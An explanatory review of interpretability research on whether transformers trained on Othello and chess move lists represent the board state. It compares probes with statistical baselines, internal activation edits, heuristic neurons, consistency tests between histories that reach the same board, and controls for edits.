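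In one experiment, researchers removed the ending *-er* from a comparative like *taller* or a noun like *teacher*. In trained models, the change spread mainly to words in which *-er* has the same function. The pattern of spread distinguished the two functions with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.89, compared with 0.51 to 0.54 in untrained models. This is good evidence that training taught the models to treat the two endings differently. But the two kinds of word also occur near different words, so the co-occurrence null predicts a difference too. Testing whether those neighbouring words are enough to produce the difference would still require retraining on edited text.

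## Board games, where the training data are fully known

Nobody can list every regularity in a web-sized body of text, so nobody knows how much of a language model's map or calendar the best statistical explanation could account for. Researchers can get much closer to an answer with a board game, because they can write the program that generates the games and then calculate how well any summary of the past moves predicts the board. The network trains only on lists of moves, but the rules determine the board exactly from those moves, so the probe's labels contain no errors.

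Most of this work uses Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps opposing discs along a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A filled square stays filled, but its disc can change colour many times.

### The same moves, a different board

Name each square by a letter for its row and a number for its column. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, D5 and E4 are white, and black moves first. Here are two ways to play the same four moves:

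| Move | White plays C4 first | Discs that change colour | White plays C6 first | Discs that change colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black | C5 | D5 | C5 | D5 |
| 2, white | C4 | D4 | C6 | D5 |
| 3, black | E3 | D4, E4 | E3 | E4 |
| 4, white | C6 | C5 | C4 | C5 |
| D5 at the end | | Black | | White |

Each player fills the same squares in both games, and the final boards differ only at D5. Black's next move can be B3 only if D5 is black, and D6 only if D5 is white. Counts of past moves can't determine which of the two is legal, even if we know who made each move.

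They do give odds. If players choose at random among their legal moves, the game with C4 first has probability 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/180, and the other has probability 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/240. No other order of these moves is legal for the same players. Someone who knows only who played where should therefore guess that D5 is black, and will be right 4 times in 7. For any summary S of the moves, the best possible accuracy is

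accuracy(S) = average over positions of the largest P(colour | S)

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) estimates such baselines by fitting classifiers to summaries that omit colour changes. Always guessing the most common answer is right for 46 percent of squares. Knowing the move number and the square's position raises this to 62 percent, and knowing who filled the square and when raises it to 80 percent. Even the fullest summary is identical for D5 in the two games above. It covers only the square itself and its distance from the latest move, not who holds the neighbouring squares, so a better baseline that omits colour changes probably exists.

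### Othello-GPT and its board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Each of the 60 playable squares was a token with a random starting vector, so the vectors did not initially encode that C4 is next to C5. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01 percent of positions, compared with 93.29 percent before training.

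"Emergent World Representations" tested whether its Othello network had memorised whole games by training another network without any game that opens with C5, one of black's four possible first moves. Although this withheld a quarter of all possible games, the rate of illegal moves rose only to 0.02 percent. Memorised games therefore can't explain the low error rate, but learned regularities still can, because the remaining games contain the same local patterns and often reach the same boards in a different order.

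A linear probe did poorly at telling whether a square was black, white or empty, but a nonlinear probe classified 98.3 percent of squares correctly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might be computing the board itself rather than reading it from the network. The random-weight network partly addresses this objection, since the same kind of probe reached only 74.6 percent on it. But the gap could also arise if training put the moves into a form that makes the board easier for the probe to compute.

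*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this worry by labelling each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour. With these labels, a linear probe got 99.6 percent of squares right. Let m be +1 for the mover's own disc and −1 for an opponent's, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = +1. A linear probe can add m and t but not multiply them, so it can't recover the colour even when the activations contain both.

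Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, moved to chess and to games between people. The networks trained on 16 million games from the website Lichess, one character at a time, and 99.8 percent of the larger network's moves were legal. Karvonen trained separate linear probes for white's and black's turns, each choosing among 13 possible contents for a square. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe got right at its best layer:

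| Game and probe | Trained network | Random weights | Garg's summary without colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, black or white, linear | 79.6 | 73.3 | 80 |
| Othello, black or white, nonlinear | 98.3 | 74.6 | 80 |
| Othello, own or opponent's, linear | 99.6 | 37.0 | 81 |
| Chess, linear | 99.6 | 74.7 | – |

The scores come from different sets of games, so small differences between them mean little. The figure of 37.0 is also suspiciously low, because always answering "empty" does better. Li and colleagues' random-weight scores are more useful.

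The probe that classifies squares as the player's own or the opponent's clearly beats chance, random weights and a baseline that records who filled each square. The linear probe for black and white beats random weights by 6 points but doesn't beat the recording baseline. Garg's version of that linear probe scored 74 percent, well below that baseline. The decoding evidence that the model represents a board therefore depends on the nonlinear probe and on labeling squares as own or opponent's instead of black or white.

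The chess probe does better on the trained model than on one with random weights, but it still needs to be compared with a baseline like Garg's. Such a baseline might score high, because chess pieces don't change colour and the notation names both the piece and its destination. The last piece to land on a square is therefore a good first guess at what stands there.

None of these results rules out a richer statistical explanation. Garg notes that a baseline with rough rules for colour changes would score higher than 80 percent, and that with enough such rules it would compute the board. The Othello-GPT results show that a network trained on sequences can learn more than which items occur and who produced them, but they can't rule out that the network learns regularities of the sequences, because the rules of Othello are themselves such regularities.

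### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues next tested whether the network uses what the probe decodes. They chose a square and changed the activation x in small steps until the nonlinear probe gave the square a different colour:

x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's error on the altered board)

They did this at several layers in a row, because otherwise later layers restore part of the original board. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared those with the network's N most likely moves. They counted both wrong moves and missing ones, so every mistake counted twice.

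With the edit, the network's moves averaged 0.12 errors per board on 1,000 altered boards that a real game could reach, and 0.06 on 1,000 that no game can reach. Without the edit, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59.

The unreachable boards are the most informative because no sequence of moves leads to them, so the network can't have memorized which moves are legal there. It has to derive the legal moves from information about separate squares or patterns, which it can combine in new ways.

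Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a fixed vector for the chosen square and its new state. The model then made 0.10 errors on average when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

Karvonen edited the chess network to delete a piece it was about to move. The share of its moves that would be legal without that piece rose from 40.5 to 92.0 percent. Much of the rise could come from suppressing the deleted piece's moves, which had made up most of the illegal ones. But only 85.4 percent of the edited network's moves were legal with the piece still on the board. At least 6.6 percent were therefore legal only without it, such as moving the queen to the square it had occupied, and suppressing the piece's moves wouldn't produce these.

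### A patchwork of rules

The edits don't show how the network works out the board. The 2024 forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* examined individual neurons and found narrow rules. When a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 already hold discs, one neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's colour. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. It also works only for those squares, whereas a general rule would apply anywhere on the board.

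Other neurons detect patterns that make one particular move legal, and 610 of them do so almost perfectly. The best guess in the post is that the network has only a collection of independent rules, though the evidence doesn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to find such neurons.

Defenders reply in the comments on the post that a patchwork may be close to the best this kind of network can do. A transformer can't replay a long game move by move, updating the board as a person would, because no layer can use its own results from earlier moves as input. Replaying 60 moves this way would take about 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight.

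A patchwork of heuristics that gets 99.6 percent of squares right still computes the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports growing agreement that a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. This definition doesn't specify how the network arrives at the representation, so under it Othello-GPT has a world model made of heuristics. The paper also varies the rules so that the same list of moves leads to different boards, which should help distinguish a representation of the board from a record of the moves.

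The patchwork of local rules matters more for how far the network's abilities extend, since local rules can fail where a general one would not. There are signs of this late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct legal moves increasingly often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board, and the probes become less accurate. This is possibly because any given empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up, so a shortcut may be enough. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability of illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58, but they still conclude that the network largely follows the rules.

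### One board, two histories

If two lists of moves lead to the same board, the same continuations are legal after both. Vafa, Chen and colleagues used this to test networks without looking inside them in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). For each pair of lists, they sampled 30 continuations in which the network gave every move a probability above 1 percent after one list, then checked whether every move also exceeded 1 percent after the other. A pair failed if any of its continuations failed this check. A companion test measured how many of the real differences between two distinct boards appeared in the network's predictions.

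They ran both tests on Othello networks and on transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan:

| Training data | Same state, same continuations | Real differences recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The Manhattan results are a warning for studies of maps in language models, because they show that a probe can decode the current location from a network that has no consistent map. In the network trained on shortest routes, a linear probe identified the current intersection 91 percent of the time, and nearly every next turn was legal. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 percent of the network's turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. The street map they reconstructed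 from the random-walk network's routes included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets.

Othello-GPT passes these tests when trained on random games, which supports the claim that it tracks the board. The version trained on championship games fails, but the test is a little unfair in that case. Experts avoid bad moves, and the moves leading to a board may reveal how strong the players are, so even a perfect predictor could make different predictions for the same board reached in two ways. Karvonen's chess network does estimate the players' skill.

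But that can't explain why the championship network failed so often after unusual moves. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 percent of its moves with random legal ones, only 5 percent of its games stayed legal, compared with 97 percent for the network trained on random games.

The championship set was also more than a hundred times smaller, so the effects of variety and quantity are hard to separate. Karvonen's results suggest that a large number of human games can be enough for accurate probes and fairly successful edits, but Karvonen didn't run Vafa and colleagues' tests. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a harsher test for chess, in which an adversary searches for legal games that lead the network to make an illegal move. Ordinary text resembles championship games in that people choose their words for a purpose instead of sampling everything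 the language allows. The result for random games may therefore be a poor guide to language models.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked what a trained network carries over to a new task. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled games, and recorded its answers for other games. Repeating this with fresh labels gives two scores:

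respects the board = P(same answer | same board)

distinguishes boards = 1 − P(same answer | different boards)

A network that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second, so both are needed. A network that generalised from the board would do well on both. The Othello networks instead generalised from the set of legal next moves, so different boards with the same legal moves tended to get similar answers.

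This is evidence against the idea that the network organises positions mainly by the state of the board, but it doesn't show that the network has no representation of the board. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was wrong on 1.7 percent of squares at the second-to-last layer and on 4.6 percent at the final layer, where only the next move matters. Further training may build on what is most prominent at the end of the network and make little use of the board representation in the middle layers.

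### Controls for an edit

A successful edit shows that changing the decoded information changes the output. Researchers can test this unusually precisely in Othello, because the rules determine which moves should appear and disappear. But when researchers steer a language model with a pain direction, many different outputs could count as success.

But the Othello and chess studies compare their edits mainly with no edit at all. That leaves several other explanations, each of which needs its own control:

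| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A random direction of the same length | Any push of this size would work |
| A random direction with the same total effect on the output | Any disturbance this strong would work |
| The same edit for another square | The direction isn't specific to the chosen square |
| Probes for all the other squares after the edit | The edit changes more of the board than intended |

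A random push of equal length is a weak control for an edit along a probe's direction. Othello-GPT's activations have 512 dimensions, so a random push typically moves the activation only about 4 percent (1/√512) as far along that direction as the edit does, and the network may hardly react. Researchers therefore lengthen the random push until it changes the move probabilities as much as the edit does, then check which one produces the correct legal moves.

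The Othello edits would probably pass the control, since a random disturbance is very unlikely to turn one set of legal moves into exactly the right new one. The control matters more for other edits. Subtracting Karvonen's vector for player skill cut the larger chess network's win rate against a weak setting of the program Stockfish from 69.6 to 11.9 percent, but many kinds of damage could cause such a drop. Adding the vector in games that began with 20 random moves raised the win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 percent, which is much less likely to be the result of damage. Deleting chess pieces also had side effects. In one of Karvonen's examples, removing a pawn made the other pawns less distinct in the probes' output.

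Unlike the learned maps that Sutter and colleagues tested on random networks, the board probes are trained only to predict the board, and their training does not reward legal moves after an edit. However, researchers chose the layers and strength of the edits to get good results, so they should report the final score on boards they did not use to make that choice.

An edit can also succeed where the network doesn't normally depend on the representation. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues' edits left 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit, even though the network often computes the legal moves before it computes the full board. The network may represent the board but also have a shortcut for finding legal moves. To find out how much it relies on the board, researchers would have to delete the board information and count how many legal moves the network then misses.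 An equally large deletion elsewhere would serve as the control.
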